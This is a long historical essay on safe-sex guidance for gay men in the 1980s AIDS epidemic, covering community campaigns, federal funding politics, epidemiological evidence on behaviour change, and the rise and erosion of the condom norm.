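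The Public Health Service aimed its own teaching at doctors and other health workers and left the education of high-risk groups largely to the leaders of those groups. It gave them little money. Public education received 2% of the service's AIDS budget in the 1984 fiscal year and about 4% in 1985. Congress had set aside $150,000 for prevention projects by community groups in 1984, through the US Conference of Mayors, but decisions on which projects to fund were not due until early 1985. Jeff Levi of the National Gay Task Force complained that if the government meant to leave prevention to gay men, "they should at least provide some funding".

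### Newspapers, posters and city money

The New York writers reached a national audience before they had a booklet to distribute. Berkowitz records in *My Safe Sex Writing 1982-2010* that the Gay Press Association's wire service carried their attack on promiscuity and that a Sacramento paper ran it in February 1983. Men far from Greenwich Village could then read the argument for changing sexual habits.

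San Francisco's effort was more organised. *Marketing Safe Sex* (Brier, 2006) traces it through the records of the San Francisco AIDS Foundation, which wanted to reach men where they met for sex. In August 1983 the foundation's board authorised its acting director, Ed Power, to work with bathhouse owners. Late that year he asked them to give every customer a condom and to hold "safe sex" parties where men could learn to use one. In January 1984 the foundation printed 2,000 copies of a poster for the baths, *You Can Have Fun (and be safe too)*, with a picture of two naked men embracing and an instruction to use condoms.

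The foundation then borrowed methods from advertising. A market research firm donated $5,000 worth of work in 1984, and the foundation began showing draft campaigns to small groups of gay men, who discussed them and voted for the ones they liked. Les Pappas, who designed campaigns there, modelled them on condom promotion in developing countries, which he had learned about in the Peace Corps. By the spring of 1985, an expensive gift shop in the Castro, the city's main gay neighbourhood, was displaying "designer" condoms, which the owner thought made great presents.

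The city health department's AIDS Office paid for some of this by funding the foundation and similar groups to produce prevention material. As Brier puts it, the city could control the content without being "intellectually responsible" for it. This presumably suited both sides, since the foundation got money and the city did not have to write about anal sex. The city was funding this work well before the CDC gave firm advice on condoms, so San Francisco was not simply a case of gay men acting while government stood by.

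Advice that travelled through gay newspapers, gay bars and shops in the Castro had trouble reaching men who did not use them. In the summer of 1983 Billy S. Jones, of a local group called Black and White Men Together, warned the foundation that many Black people saw AIDS as a white gay disease. A staff member later worked out that Black people made up 13% of the city's population but only 4% of the people the foundation's market researchers reached. In 1986 the foundation interviewed 28 people prominent in the city's minority communities, who explained that many Black and Latino men who had sex with men did not think of themselves as homosexual or read gay publications. Activists of colour had already started a task force in 1985 and published their own brochure that December.

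The foundation eventually influenced national practice. The CDC's 1983 advice on AIDS did not mention condoms, but in 1987 the agency invited Pappas to Atlanta, where he told health officials and manufacturers how to promote condoms to gay men.

### The Denver Principles

Men with AIDS also wanted a say in the organisations forming around them. At public meetings about AIDS in New York, experts and community leaders did most of the talking. Callen complained that the organisers brought patients in at the end, like "performing bears", to make the audience cry before asking for donations.

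Paul Lorch, editor of San Francisco's *Bay Area Reporter*, had written that suicide was a reasonable response to an AIDS diagnosis. Campbell and 21 other men with AIDS sent a letter criticising his coverage. Wright quotes Lorch telling most of them in reply that the only thing they had ever given to gay life was their "calamity". Soon afterwards, Campbell and Gary Walsh announced a new group for AIDS patients only.

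In June 1983 about a dozen men with AIDS went to a conference of gay and lesbian health workers in Denver. Eight came from New York, three from San Francisco and two or three from elsewhere. The San Franciscans worried that the New Yorkers would talk too much about medical theory, and Berkowitz was irritated by all the hugging. Callen and Campbell still wrote a joint statement, later known as the Denver Principles, and the men took turns reading it aloud from the stage.

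They rejected the word "victims" and asked to be called people with AIDS. They wanted a role "at every level of decision-making", including seats on the boards of the organisations that served them, and an equal hearing at every AIDS conference. They also wanted doctors to say which theory of the cause they favoured, since it affected their advice. A safe-sex booklet had already done this.

The document presented safe sex as both a right and a duty. People with AIDS were entitled to sexual lives as full as anyone else's, but they should replace dangerous practices with low-risk ones and tell potential partners about their health. Campbell, who had no objection to anonymous sex or many partners, and Callen, who had campaigned against promiscuity, could both accept this position. The health workers in the audience gave them a standing ovation.

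The statement was not binding, and the men had no power to put a patient on a board. It is also parochial in places, since only gay men wrote it. But it gave later groups a claim they could press. It led to a National Association of People With AIDS, and its ideas shaped ACT UP, the protest movement that began in New York in 1987 and later influenced drug research and approval.

### Opposition among gay men

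Callen and Berkowitz had a harder time at home, where critics called them "sex negative" and "self-hating", according to POZ. Berkowitz told the magazine, "We got off on the wrong foot, and it really hurt us." He meant the earlier articles on promiscuity as much as the booklet. In HIV Plus's *Mr. Safe Sex* (2009), he recalled Callen's discovery that gay men used the word "promiscuity" happily when celebrating it, but took it as an attack on gay sexuality when somebody used it as a criticism.

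As a result, the sensible advice about condoms came from two men whom many readers already disliked. Campbell avoided this problem by presenting safe sex as a way to keep enjoying sex.

Berkowitz blames gay leaders for taking "two agonizing years" after the booklet to agree on what to say in the New York area's first safe-sex campaign. He says they took so long because they hated the booklet's authors and cared about looking respectable. That would put the campaign in about May 1985. But in February 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment had already cited a brochure, *Healthy Sex Is Great Sex*, by a Safer Sex Committee of New York. One brochure is not a campaign, but it shows that a New York group had printed frank advice somewhat earlier than Berkowitz's account might suggest.

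His explanation is also too simple. Gay Men's Health Crisis was willing to buy the whole print run if the authors took out their theory of the disease, so at least one important organisation objected to the theory rather than the advice. Still, the comparison with San Francisco is awkward for New York's leaders, because the San Francisco AIDS Foundation had posters in the baths by early 1984, when the city had less than a quarter as many AIDS cases as New York.

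### Federal money and its conditions

By 1985 the CDC was inviting community groups to apply for grants to teach gay men about safe sex. After seeing what some groups wanted to publish, it worried that it would be accused of "funding pornography" and put eight applications worth more than $1.6 million on hold for several months, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Proposes Local Review of AIDS Warnings* reported in January 1986.

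The agency released the money under new rules. Each group had to set up a local panel of at least five people to approve its material, and most of the panel had to come from outside the intended audience. The wording had to be clear to that audience and "unoffensive to most educated adults" outside it. Pictures could suggest safer sex but not show it. A panel made up mostly of heterosexuals could therefore decide whether a leaflet for gay men was too rude to print. Levi replied that sex education had to be explicit to work. Two months later the same agency recommended condoms and called for education programmes aimed at high-risk groups.

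Congress went further after October 1987, when Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina held up comic books on the Senate floor. Gay Men's Health Crisis had produced the pocket-sized series to show men how and when to use condoms. According to the National Library of Medicine, no federal money had paid for producing or distributing them. Congress still passed the Helms amendment, which required AIDS education that used funds from the act to emphasise abstinence from homosexual activity. It also barred the CDC from funding material that would "promote, encourage, and condone" such activity, as quoted by the historian Dan Royles.

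The amendment was a binding rule, and it restricted safe-sex advice. It applied only to federal money, so Gay Men's Health Crisis could go on printing its comics with private donations, but groups without rich donors were less able to do this. Royles argues that for at least a few years the amendment largely kept federal funds away from education aimed at the people most at risk. When the CDC began giving grants to minority organisations in 1988, only one of the first 32 recipients identified itself as gay. It used the money to start workshops for gay men of colour, which included races to put a condom on a dildo. A newspaper columnist attacked the workshops in 1990, and a former staff member recalled that the programme lost its federal funding over the row.

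The household brochure also survived political difficulties. In September 1987, President Reagan's chief domestic policy adviser denied that the White House had held up the mailing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Start Distributing New AIDS Brochure*. Congress eventually specified that nobody outside the health department had to clear the text, and Koop told reporters, "We took them at their word."

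The government had thus adopted the gay writers' advice to use condoms but left out most of the advice that went with it. The national brochure was for everyone, in language a 12-year-old could follow, so it did not explain how to bring up condoms with a stranger in a bathhouse or suggest that using one could be erotic. Community groups still had to supply that advice.

### The bathhouses

Men could ignore advice, and some people thought the epidemic was too serious to leave them that choice. Bathhouses, where a man could have several partners in a night, were the obvious target. San Francisco's health director ordered the city's baths to close in October 1984, but a court soon let them reopen under restrictions. A year later, New York State gave its local officials the power to close such places. In March 1986 the CDC backed state and local action to "regulate or close" establishments that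 made high-risk behaviour easier, though only a city or state could order this.

Many of the activists who promoted condoms opposed closing the bathhouses. Pappas argued that men who could not have sex in the baths would have it elsewhere, where educators could not reach them. A bathhouse owner could at least put up posters and hand a condom to everyone who came in. The San Francisco police had also watched and raided bars that served gay men for much of the century, and few gay activists wanted to give the authorities a new reason to do it.

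Supporters of closure could answer that posters did not protect men who ignored them, and that owners made money from the sex. Closing the baths could prevent infections, even among men who never used condoms, if many customers then had fewer partners. But if most moved to parks or private parties, closure would achieve little and educators would lose their audience.

Whichever side was right, closing the bathhouses was a different policy from the one in the safe-sex guides. Callen and Berkowitz had told men who were going to keep visiting bathhouses how to do so more safely. The closure orders applied to the businesses and did not require men to wear condoms when they had sex at home.

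## Did the guidance change behaviour and slow infection?

Gay men in the worst-hit American cities changed their sexual habits a great deal during the 1980s, and HIV spread among them much more slowly after 1984. It is harder to say how much the safe-sex guides contributed, because the men were also watching friends die and reading about AIDS in the news.

The best figures come from San Francisco, where researchers followed sexual behaviour and HIV infection in the same men. The San Francisco Men's Health Study began in June 1984 in the part of the city with the most early AIDS cases. About 18,000 gay men lived there, according to *Homosexual Men in San Francisco*, a modelling study from the early 1990s. The researchers enrolled 1,034 single men aged 25 to 55 through area probability sampling, which selects people at random within a district instead of relying on volunteers. Many other studies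 recruited men at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases, and those men tended to have more partners than average.

*The San Francisco Men's Health Study* (Winkelstein, Samuel and colleagues, 1987) reported that prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time, rose among gay and bisexual men from an estimated 22.8% in the second half of 1982 to 48.6% in the second half of 1984, and then stayed at about 50%. It also reported that incidence, the rate at which uninfected men became infected, fell steeply.

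| Period | Annual incidence among uninfected gay and bisexual men |
|---|---|
| 1982 to 1984 | 18.4% |
| First half of 1985 | 5.4% |
| Second half of 1985 | 3.1% |
| First half of 1986 | 4.2% |

High-risk sexual practices fell by 60% or more. A follow-up by Winkelstein, Wiley and colleagues (1988), also titled *The San Francisco Men's Health Study*, found that incidence had dropped to 0.7% a year by the second half of 1987 and that risky practices were down by about 80%. It put incidence in early 1985 at 5.9%, slightly above the earlier figure, so incidence had fallen by 88% since then.

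The small changes in the table mean little. Even if all 1,034 men had been gay and half of them uninfected, an annual rate of 4.2% would amount to about 11 new infections in six months, and 3.1% to about eight. The 18.4% figure for 1982 to 1984 is an estimate, because recruitment started only in 1984. It matches the fall in the uninfected share from 77.2% to 51.4% over those two years, which is a loss of 18.4% of the remaining uninfected men each year. The figure is therefore an average, and incidence may already have been falling during that period.

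Stored blood samples suggest that HIV infection did slow in San Francisco. In hepatitis B vaccine trials at the city's public clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, 320 of the men who took part later agreed to have their old samples tested for HIV. *Prevalence, incidence, and progression of human immunodeficiency virus infection* (Hessol, Lifson and colleagues, 1989) found that new infections among them peaked in 1980–82, dropped significantly in 1983 and stayed low.

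### Had the virus run out of men to infect?

Prevalence might have levelled off because men had changed their behaviour, or because the virus had already reached most of the men at serious risk. Epidemiologists call the second possibility saturation.

A simple calculation seems to rule it out. An uninfected man's risk over a year depends on how many partners he has, how easily an infected partner passes on the virus, and what share of his partners are infected. If men choose partners at random and behave as they did before, only the last of these changes, and it rises with prevalence. Between late 1982 and late 1984 prevalence averaged about 35.7%, the midpoint of 22.8% and 48.6%, and incidence was 18.4%. At a prevalence of 50%, incidence should then have been:

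18.4% × 50 ÷ 35.7 ≈ 26% a year

The actual figure in the first half of 1986 was 4.2%, about a sixth of that. The shrinking number of uninfected men cannot explain the gap, because incidence is the rate of new infections among uninfected men.

However, the calculation assumes that all men ran the same risk, and they did not. Suppose that 10% of men have a 60% chance of infection each year and the other 90% have a 6% chance. In the first year, 11.4% of the whole group catch the virus. Three years later, nearly all the high-risk men have been infected, and annual incidence among the men still uninfected has almost halved, to about 6.5%, even though nobody has changed his behaviour.

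San Francisco had differences of this size. In one set of interviews with men from the city clinic, the most active tenth had a median of 329 casual partners a year, against about 36 for everyone else. The early epidemic would have hit the most active men first and left a more cautious group for researchers to follow from 1984.

*Homosexual Men in San Francisco* tried to estimate how much of the decline saturation could explain. It simulated 56,000 gay men, a tenth of whom had ten times as many partners as the rest, and adjusted the simulation to match the estimated numbers of HIV infections and AIDS cases in the city. In the best-fitting version, 90% of the very active men had HIV by 1982, while prevalence among the others peaked at 28% in 1984, so there was considerable saturation, but only among the very active men.

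The model fit best when it included both saturation and behaviour change, with men finding new partners at a rate that fell by 39% a year from August 1981 to the end of 1986. When the modellers left behaviour unchanged and matched the early AIDS cases, the simulation produced too many cases in later years. A version that relied on behaviour change alone, with all men equally active, could match the figures only if men had started cutting down on partners in April 1979, two years before anyone had heard of AIDS.

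The modellers concluded that behaviour change mattered more than saturation, because the model fit worst without it. That is a crude way to compare two causes, and a simulation with more than two levels of activity might allow saturation a larger role. The modellers acknowledged that they could not measure how far their model departed from reality.

Gonorrhoea rates provide a check that needs no simulation. Men can be cured of gonorrhoea and catch it again, so it does not run out of men to infect as HIV can. CDC's *Declining Rates of Rectal and Pharyngeal Gonorrhea Among Males* reports that the rate of rectal and throat gonorrhoea in Manhattan men aged 15 to 44 fell by 59% between 1980 and 1983, from 485 to 201 per 100,000. Among women in New York City, gonorrhoea became slightly more common over the same period. First visits by men to the clinic that reported most of the cases fell by only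 about 4%, so the decline was not simply due to men no longer getting tested.

The drop was even larger in the Seattle area, where gonorrhoea cases among gay and bisexual men at the public clinic fell 96%, from 720 in 1982 to 27 in 1988, according to CDC's *Trends in Gonorrhea in Homosexually Active Men*. Gonorrhoea in the county's whole population fell 27%. Gay men must have changed their behaviour, because saturation cannot explain these figures, although it may explain part of the slowdown in HIV.

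### Fewer partners first, then safer sex

At first the main change was that men had fewer partners. Martin (1987), in *The impact of AIDS on gay male sexual behavior patterns*, interviewed 745 gay men in New York in 1985 and asked how their sex lives had changed since they heard about AIDS. They reported 78% fewer partners. Condom use during anal sex had risen from 1.5% to 20%, but most anal sex was still unprotected two years after *How to Have Sex in an Epidemic* came out. The share of men who abstained from gay sex did not change.

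This was nearly the reverse of the booklet's advice, which put changing the kind of sex ahead of cutting down on partners.

Interviews with men from the San Francisco clinic show both kinds of change. Researchers asked the men how many casual partners they had over four months and how often they had receptive anal sex in which the partner ejaculated. They multiplied the two answers to get an index of risk. Dividing the index by the number of partners gives a rough idea of how common this practice was in casual sex.

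| Year | Average number of casual partners in four months | Risk index | Index divided by partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 29.3 | 10.9 | 37% |
| 1984 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 1985 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 7% |

Men had halved their number of casual partners by 1984, but nearly a quarter of their casual sex still carried the highest risk. A year later that share had fallen to 7%. Condoms, withdrawal or giving up anal sex could each have caused the drop, and the guides had recommended all three in some form.

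Men who had fewer partners but made no other change often remained at risk. CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985* describes 60 men from the same clinic who were free of HIV in 1984. About 14 months later, nine of them were infected. Five of the nine had reduced their number of partners in the meantime. Two reported sex with only one steady partner, and both had been the receptive partner in anal sex with him.

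By August 1985, 73% of the men in that group had HIV, compared with 4.5% in 1978. If prevalence doubles, a man who halves his number of partners faces roughly the same risk as before. The man in Callen and Berkowitz's example, who has sex only twelve times a year, was in a similar position.

By 1987 the change in San Francisco had gone further. The Office of Technology Assessment's *How Effective Is AIDS Education?* (1988) cites a study in which the share of gay men who had receptive anal sex fell from 34% to 8% between 1985 and 1987, and the share who had insertive anal sex fell from 37% to 3%. In Los Angeles, Chicago, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, about half of gay men were still having anal sex in 1986 and 1987, but only about 1% of the uninfected men in studies there were catching HIV each year, about as few as in San Francisco. Lower prevalence, condoms and steady relationships may explain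 this. So a low infection rate is not, by itself, good evidence that men in a city had changed their behaviour as much as men in San Francisco had.

Nearly all of these figures on behaviour rely on what men told interviewers, and some men probably gave the answers they thought researchers wanted. But exaggeration cannot explain the whole pattern. *Sexual Seroadaptation* points out that rectal gonorrhoea and HIV incidence fell along with reported risky sex in San Francisco during the 1980s.

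Becker and Joseph (1988), in *AIDS and behavioral change to reduce risk*, reviewed the published studies and found that behaviour had changed rapidly and profoundly, but incompletely. In a passage quoted by the National Academies, they suggested that for some groups of gay men it might be "the most rapid and profound response to a health threat" on record. They also found that averages hid a good deal of change in both directions, as individual men adopted safer habits and then dropped them.

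### How much was due to the guides?

New HIV infections began falling too early for the guides to have started the decline. *Homosexual Men in San Francisco* gives yearly estimates of new infections among the city's gay men. The estimates scale up blood test results from small groups of men to the whole city, so only the general trend is reliable.

| Year | Estimated new infections | Guidance and other events in San Francisco |
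|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4,390 | None |
| 1981 | 5,721 | First reports of the disease, from June |
| 1982 | 4,337 | *Play Fair!*, late June |
| 1983 | 2,362 | *Can We Talk?*; city health department brochure |
| 1984 | 1,269 | Condom posters in the baths |
| 1985 | 762 | Advertising campaign; HIV test, from March |
| 1986 | 720 | |

Infections were already about a quarter lower in 1982 than in 1981, but *Play Fair!* did not appear until the middle of 1982. Some of this early fall occurred because many of the most sexually active men were already infected. The simulations also placed the start of behaviour change before the pamphlet, usually in 1981 or early 1982, although moving the date by six months made little difference to how well they fit the data. Rectal gonorrhoea in the city held steady until 1981 and then dropped quickly, which suggests that behaviour began to change around the start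 of 1982.

Gonorrhoea in New York fell most in 1982 and 1983. Callen and Berkowitz's booklet came out in May 1983, so it cannot have caused the 1982 fall, and annual figures are too coarse to show how much of the 1983 fall came before May. The booklet's small first printing also limited the effect it could have.

At the Manhattan clinic, the share of throat tests that came back positive fell by 65% between 1980 and 1983, and the share of rectal tests by 46%. Rectal infections should have fallen faster than throat infections if men had mainly been using condoms for anal sex, whereas having fewer partners would reduce both. Callen and Berkowitz had called for men to have fewer partners, but so had several doctors' groups, and frightened men could have decided to do so without any guidance.

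McKusick, Horstman and Coates (1985), in *AIDS and sexual behavior reported by gay men in San Francisco*, examined whether men who knew the safe-sex advice behaved more safely than men who didn't. In November 1983 they surveyed 655 men, including some who went to bathhouses, some who went to bars, and some who went to neither. Each described his sex life in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier. Men who were single or in open relationships reported much less high-risk sex than before, but they had not replaced it with low-risk sex. The guides had made some effort to suggest safer alternatives, but few men seemed to have taken them up by then.

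Most of the men knew the health guidelines, but knowing them had no relation to how they behaved. Behaviour was related to whether a man knew someone in the advanced stages of AIDS, and to his reasons for having sex, such as relieving tension or expressing his gay identity. This counts against the idea that pamphlets changed behaviour by informing people. But when nearly everyone knows the guidelines, a survey has few uninformed men to compare with the others, so it may miss an effect of knowledge. The advice might also have worked by changing what men expected of each other, which would affect even those who had never read a guide. Neither point shows that the guides had an effect, but together they make the result weaker evidence against one.

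A stronger challenge comes from Britain, where HIV infections among gay men fell before the national education campaign of 1986. Hilliard, Jenkins and colleagues (2007), in *Informal knowledge transfer in the period before formal health education programmes*, looked for advice that could have prompted men to change their behaviour. They found 50 articles on AIDS in eight national newspapers between April and June 1983. Only seven mentioned sexual transmission explicitly, and the only advice on safer sex was a vague suggestion in some of them to have fewer partners. The newspaper *Gay News* printed no specific advice until February 1984, when it quoted a doctor who told men to "take fewer partners, but not necessarily have less sex".

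The researchers found no organised campaign by gay men in these years. They suspected that informal conversation and the deaths of friends and acquaintances accounted for much of the change in behaviour. Travellers brought news from America, and a BBC documentary in April 1983 became the main topic of conversation in London's gay pubs and clubs. The search had gaps, since it covered few gay publications and *Gay News* was insolvent for part of 1983. Some travellers may also have brought American advice with them. Still, British gay men apparently reduced their risk with much less written guidance than men in San Francisco had.

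People who injected drugs also began to change without official help. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many had learned about AIDS by 1983 from the news and from other users, before any official programme reached them. In one group of methadone patients in New York City, more than half said they had changed how they injected.

CDC's *Self-Reported Behavioral Change Among Gay and Bisexual Men* describes a telephone survey of 500 men in San Francisco in August 1984. The San Francisco AIDS Foundation used the results to plan advertisements against anal sex without a condom and oral sex with exchange of semen. In April 1985, interviewers called 301 of the men again. The share who were celibate, monogamous or had unsafe sex only with a steady partner had risen from 69% to 81%.

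The survey had no comparison group of men who had not seen the advertisements, and the CDC declined to credit any one source. The HIV test became available between the two rounds of calls, and some men who learned they were infected changed their behaviour as a result. Deaths were also rising quickly.

Most plausibly, fear started the change and advice helped direct it. A man whose friends are dying may decide to have fewer partners without reading a pamphlet, but he is much less likely to work out for himself that receptive anal sex is far more dangerous than most other things he does, or to start using condoms when hardly any gay man he knows has ever bought one. The San Francisco figures fit this account, since casual sex became markedly safer between 1984 and 1985, after the guides had appeared and while the foundation was promoting similar advice. But the growing number of deaths could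 also have persuaded men to be stricter during that period, so it is unknown how much the guides contributed.

### Trials of peer persuasion

Nobody ran an experiment on the original pamphlets. Jeffrey Kelly, an American psychologist, later tested a related idea, that men would take advice more seriously from other men they liked. In a trial published in 1991, his team asked bartenders at gay bars in a small southern city to pick out the most popular customers, then trained these men to recommend safer sex in conversations with their friends. The share of men at the bars who had recently had unprotected anal sex fell from about 37% to about 28%, but changed little in two comparison cities. A randomised trial in eight American cities, published in 1997, also found a reduction in risky sex.

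These trials relied on what men reported about themselves. The US National Institute of Mental Health then sponsored a much larger trial of Kelly's method in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe. This trial also tested people for HIV and other infections. According to the results, published in 2010, risky behaviour declined about as much in the comparison communities as in those with trained opinion leaders, and there was no difference in new infections.

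People in the comparison communities had also received HIV tests, treatment for other sexually transmitted diseases and basic advice on prevention. The trial therefore measured what popular advisers add to these services, which was very little. Gay men in 1983 had no test and hardly any official advice on safer sex, so peers may have had more to contribute then. Kelly's American results partly support this, but men in those cities already knew about AIDS and condoms, and his volunteers were mainly making safer sex more acceptable among friends rather than telling them something new.

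### Who the guidance reached least

Kelly chose small cities partly because men there were still taking risks that had become much less common in San Francisco. These cities had fewer gay newspapers and organisations to spread advice, and because the epidemic reached them later, men there were less likely to have seen a friend die of AIDS. It is hard to know which mattered more.

Some men changed little even in San Francisco. In McKusick's survey, regular bathhouse customers visited about as often as they had a year earlier and met as many partners there. The survey took place a few weeks before the San Francisco AIDS Foundation began its main effort in the baths, so it cannot show whether posters and free condoms later changed these customers' behaviour.

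Younger men also did worse than the best-known figures suggest. The Men's Health Study followed only men who were at least 25 in 1984, so it missed those who became sexually active later. *Homosexual Men in San Francisco* cites a survey, reported in 1990, of gay men at the city's clinics for sexually transmitted diseases. It found HIV in 41% of the 59 men aged 20 to 24 and 61% of the 125 aged 25 to 29. Men at such clinics run higher risks than average, but most of the infected men in the younger group must have caught the virus after safe-sex advice was widely available in the city.

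Becker and Joseph found less behaviour change among urban minorities than among white gay men, which one would expect if advice spread mainly through white gay bars and newspapers, as it did in San Francisco. This gap may not have existed everywhere. In the Seattle area, gonorrhoea cases among gay and bisexual men fell sharply from 1982 to 1989 while the racial mix of patients stayed the same, so cases must have fallen about as steeply among Black men as among white men. However, the numbers were small, and only 13% of these patients in 1989 were Black.

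The gay men's guides were least useful to people who injected drugs, because they were about sex between men. Many drug users made some effort to inject more safely, but by then as many as 60% of those in the New York City area may have had HIV. They were much slower to change their sex lives, and only 14% of the New York methadone patients said they had. Most drug users were heterosexual men, and those who used condoms were more likely to do so with casual partners than with wives or girlfriends. Some men who had tested positive found that asking to use condoms at home disrupted the relationship.

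## Why did the condom norm hold, and why did it weaken?

By the late 1980s, gay men in the large American and Australian cities expected one another to use condoms for anal sex, at least with casual partners. No law required it, and nobody could check. In *Gay Men, AIDS, and the Code of the Condom*, Chambers (1994) called this expectation the condom code and tried to work out where it had come from and whether it was wise.

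### What the code asked of men

According to Chambers, AIDS organisations run largely by gay men taught that anal sex was fine with a condom. They treated this advice as a moral rule. In Chambers's words, "Not wearing a condom is not simply unwise; it is wrong." A man who went without one had failed in his duty to his partner and, some thought, to gay men in general.

A man who did use a condom owed his partners nothing more. He did not have to take an HIV test or tell anyone that he had the virus. Under the 1983 booklet and the Denver Principles, people with AIDS had also been expected to tell potential partners. Chambers admitted that some people would die under the code, because condoms can fail and nobody had to warn his partners. He accepted this for the sake of a rule that did not "divide the community against itself".

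Dropping the duty to tell partners about an infection also made the rule much easier to follow. The rule was the same for every man, infected or not, so two strangers could follow it without asking each other anything.

In *The Informal Norms of HIV Prevention*, the economist Byron Carson (2017) explains the code in terms of what men expected and what they thought was right. On this account, two men who met in a bar in 1988 would each have expected the other to use a condom, and each would also have thought he ought to use one himself. These attitudes probably reinforced each other. If condoms are normal, taking one out doesn't suggest that either man is infected, so men are more likely to do it.

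There is some evidence that such expectations matter. *On the Efficacy and Mediation of a One-on-One HIV Risk-Reduction Intervention* describes a trial of individual counselling for African American men who have sex with men. The counselling did not increase consistent condom use, but men who believed their closest friends used condoms were more likely to use them consistently. This could be because friends influence each other, or because men choose similar friends and assume those friends behave as they do.

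### How men upheld it without inspectors

*Letter to the Editor* (Carson, 2020) describes an informal norm as a main rule that ordinary people enforce themselves, with few or no further rules about how to apply it. Carson's earlier article calls the code "wholly uncoordinated". That fairly describes the enforcement, but the San Francisco AIDS Foundation had carefully coordinated the message.

*Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* (Posner and Rasmusen 1999) lists six kinds of penalty that can uphold a norm without law, and several apply to the condom norm. Going without a condom could bring its own penalty, HIV infection. A man might feel guilty afterwards, even if nobody else knew. His partner could also refuse to go ahead, although the partner would then miss out on sex that evening too.

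Other people's opinions also mattered. Martin Holt, who manages regular surveys of gay men in Australia, said in a 2017 lecture reported by aidsmap that the norm helped men know what to do in unfamiliar situations and reassured them that others would do the same. He also said that men who departed from it got a reputation for being irresponsible.

Some of the disapproval fell on men who had not broken the code. *Living by the Code of the Condom* (Ware, 2019) describes how some gay men in Sydney who had HIV were rejected, at a time when people worried about a coming "antibody apartheid", and how some gave up sex after their diagnosis. A man with HIV who used condoms had met his obligations as Chambers described them, but other men could still refuse to sleep with him.

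Compliance was always patchy. Holt pointed out that few men used condoms with their boyfriends, even when they used them with casual partners, and that the norm could make people think everyone was following it. According to Pride Source, a CDC researcher found that only one in six men who had sex with men said they always used condoms, though other studies put the figure at about half.

### A norm, or just self-interest?

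Carson thought gay men needed a norm because of free riding. When a man uses a condom, he also protects his partner's future partners, who do nothing in return. If most other men use condoms, HIV becomes rarer and he has less reason to use one. *Condoms are … like public transit* (Klassen, Fulcher and colleagues, 2019), an interview study of 19 HIV-negative gay men in Vancouver, takes its title from a remark that condoms, like public transit, are something you want everyone else to use.

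Hardman (2019), in *The law and economics of Grindr*, replied that there may be no such problem to solve. A man unsure of a partner's HIV status can pick up signals about it, such as from a dating profile, and decide to use a condom purely for his own sake. On this view, the condom code merely described what many men privately chose to do. Hardman conceded that his argument was no more conclusive than Carson's.

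Self-interest must explain much of why men used condoms, because they were afraid of dying. It less easily explains why a man who already had HIV should use one, as the norm required of him too, and it does not explain why men judged each other for not using them. Most likely, fear gave men a reason to use condoms, and the norm made it easier to act on that reason with a stranger.

### Six conditions that sustained the code

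Nobody has tested these conditions separately. They all held at roughly the same time in the 1980s, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

1. The man who took the precaution protected himself. The CDC researcher's review found that using condoms every time prevents about seven in ten HIV infections through anal sex. The insertive partner wore the condom while the receptive partner got most of the protection, but many men took both roles. Carson, in *Privately Preventing Malaria in the United States, 1900-1925*, similarly argues that people were more likely to control mosquitoes when they also gained something privately from doing it.

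2. One couple could adopt it alone. A condom worked whatever the rest of the city did, and whether or not a partner told the truth. Precautions that relied on a partner's word did worse. Jin, Prestage and colleagues (2015), in *"Any Condomless Anal Intercourse" is No Longer an Accurate Measure*, followed HIV-negative men in Sydney. Those who skipped condoms only with casual partners they believed to be uninfected caught HIV at about three times the rate of men who never had anal sex without one.

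3. It was cheap. Condoms cost little money, and they let men go on having anal sex when the obvious alternative was to give it up. They did cost some pleasure and spontaneity. Chambers noted that a man has to make the choice again every time, whereas a vasectomy takes a single decision.

4. Deaths were visible. The 1983 survey in San Francisco linked men's behaviour to knowing someone with advanced AIDS. Such deaths were a late warning, but they were hard to ignore.

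5. Trusted institutions existed. Gay newspapers, clinics and AIDS organisations passed on the rule, so men heard it from people who did not want them to stop having sex. Obeng, Kelleher and Di Giallonardo (2024), in *Molecular epidemiology to aid virtual elimination of HIV transmission in Australia*, describe similar groups there. Community AIDS councils formed after the first case in 1982 and led the teaching of gay men by other gay men, and government money helped set up a national federation in 1985.

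6. No rival gained much by refusing. A man who went without condoms took nothing from the men who used them, except perhaps a partner for the night. This condition held only roughly. In the Vancouver interviews, which took place much later, some younger men described partners who insisted on sex without a condom. One of them, aged 31, said he mostly gave in because he wanted the sex. Still, a careful man who lost out to a less careful one had lost an evening and not his livelihood.

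### Relapse before effective treatment

Visible deaths were not enough to sustain the code, which was already weakening in the early 1990s, when AIDS was still killing large numbers of American gay men and doctors could do little to stop it.

Walt Odets, a clinical psychologist, blamed the educators. In *AIDS Education*, a paper for a Dallas conference on prevention, Odets (1994) complained that they were still teaching almost the same things as in 1985, though the epidemic had profoundly changed the men they taught. He thought the early information had been essential, but he doubted that education had done much to motivate men to change. In a later talk, Odets accused educators of denying for half a decade that men were going back to unprotected sex. When they finally admitted it, one of them, from San Francisco's STOP AIDS Project, proposed frightening gay men again.

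In *Aids Education and Harm Reduction for Gay Men* (1994), Odets wrote that for several years he had watched the existing approach cause psychological damage. As a therapist he saw men who were in difficulty, so he may have overestimated how common the damage was. But Chambers was also worried, and wrote the same year that if a quarter or a third of gay men were going to catch HIV through unprotected sex by thirty or forty, gay organisations might have to tell men to give up anal sex altogether.

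A rule like this can wear people out. A man who has anal sex 50 times a year and uses a condom 95% of the time goes without two or three times a year, or about 25 times in a decade. In *Beyond Condoms*, Armstrong (1999) mocked the "moral mandate" of using a condom every time as something that not even the best little boy in the world could manage. One of the Vancouver men, aged 46, said, "I've always understood the necessity for condoms but I've always hated them."

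The small burden of using condoms did less to sustain the norm than it seemed to. Men could bear it in an emergency, but they had no date after which they could stop using condoms.

### Treatment from 1996

From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into one that most patients with access to treatment could live with for decades. Far fewer men saw friends die. In a Vancouver study of 19 men, one said that HIV was "no longer a death sentence", and another compared managing it to brushing his teeth. All 19 had used some form of drug-based prevention or had chosen partners by how well treatment controlled their HIV, so their views may not be typical.

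Carson and Hardman would both expect condom use to fall at this point. If men use condoms out of self-interest, they now have less to fear. If they use them because of a norm, they have less reason to think that everyone else will. We therefore cannot tell from the decline that followed which of the two was right.

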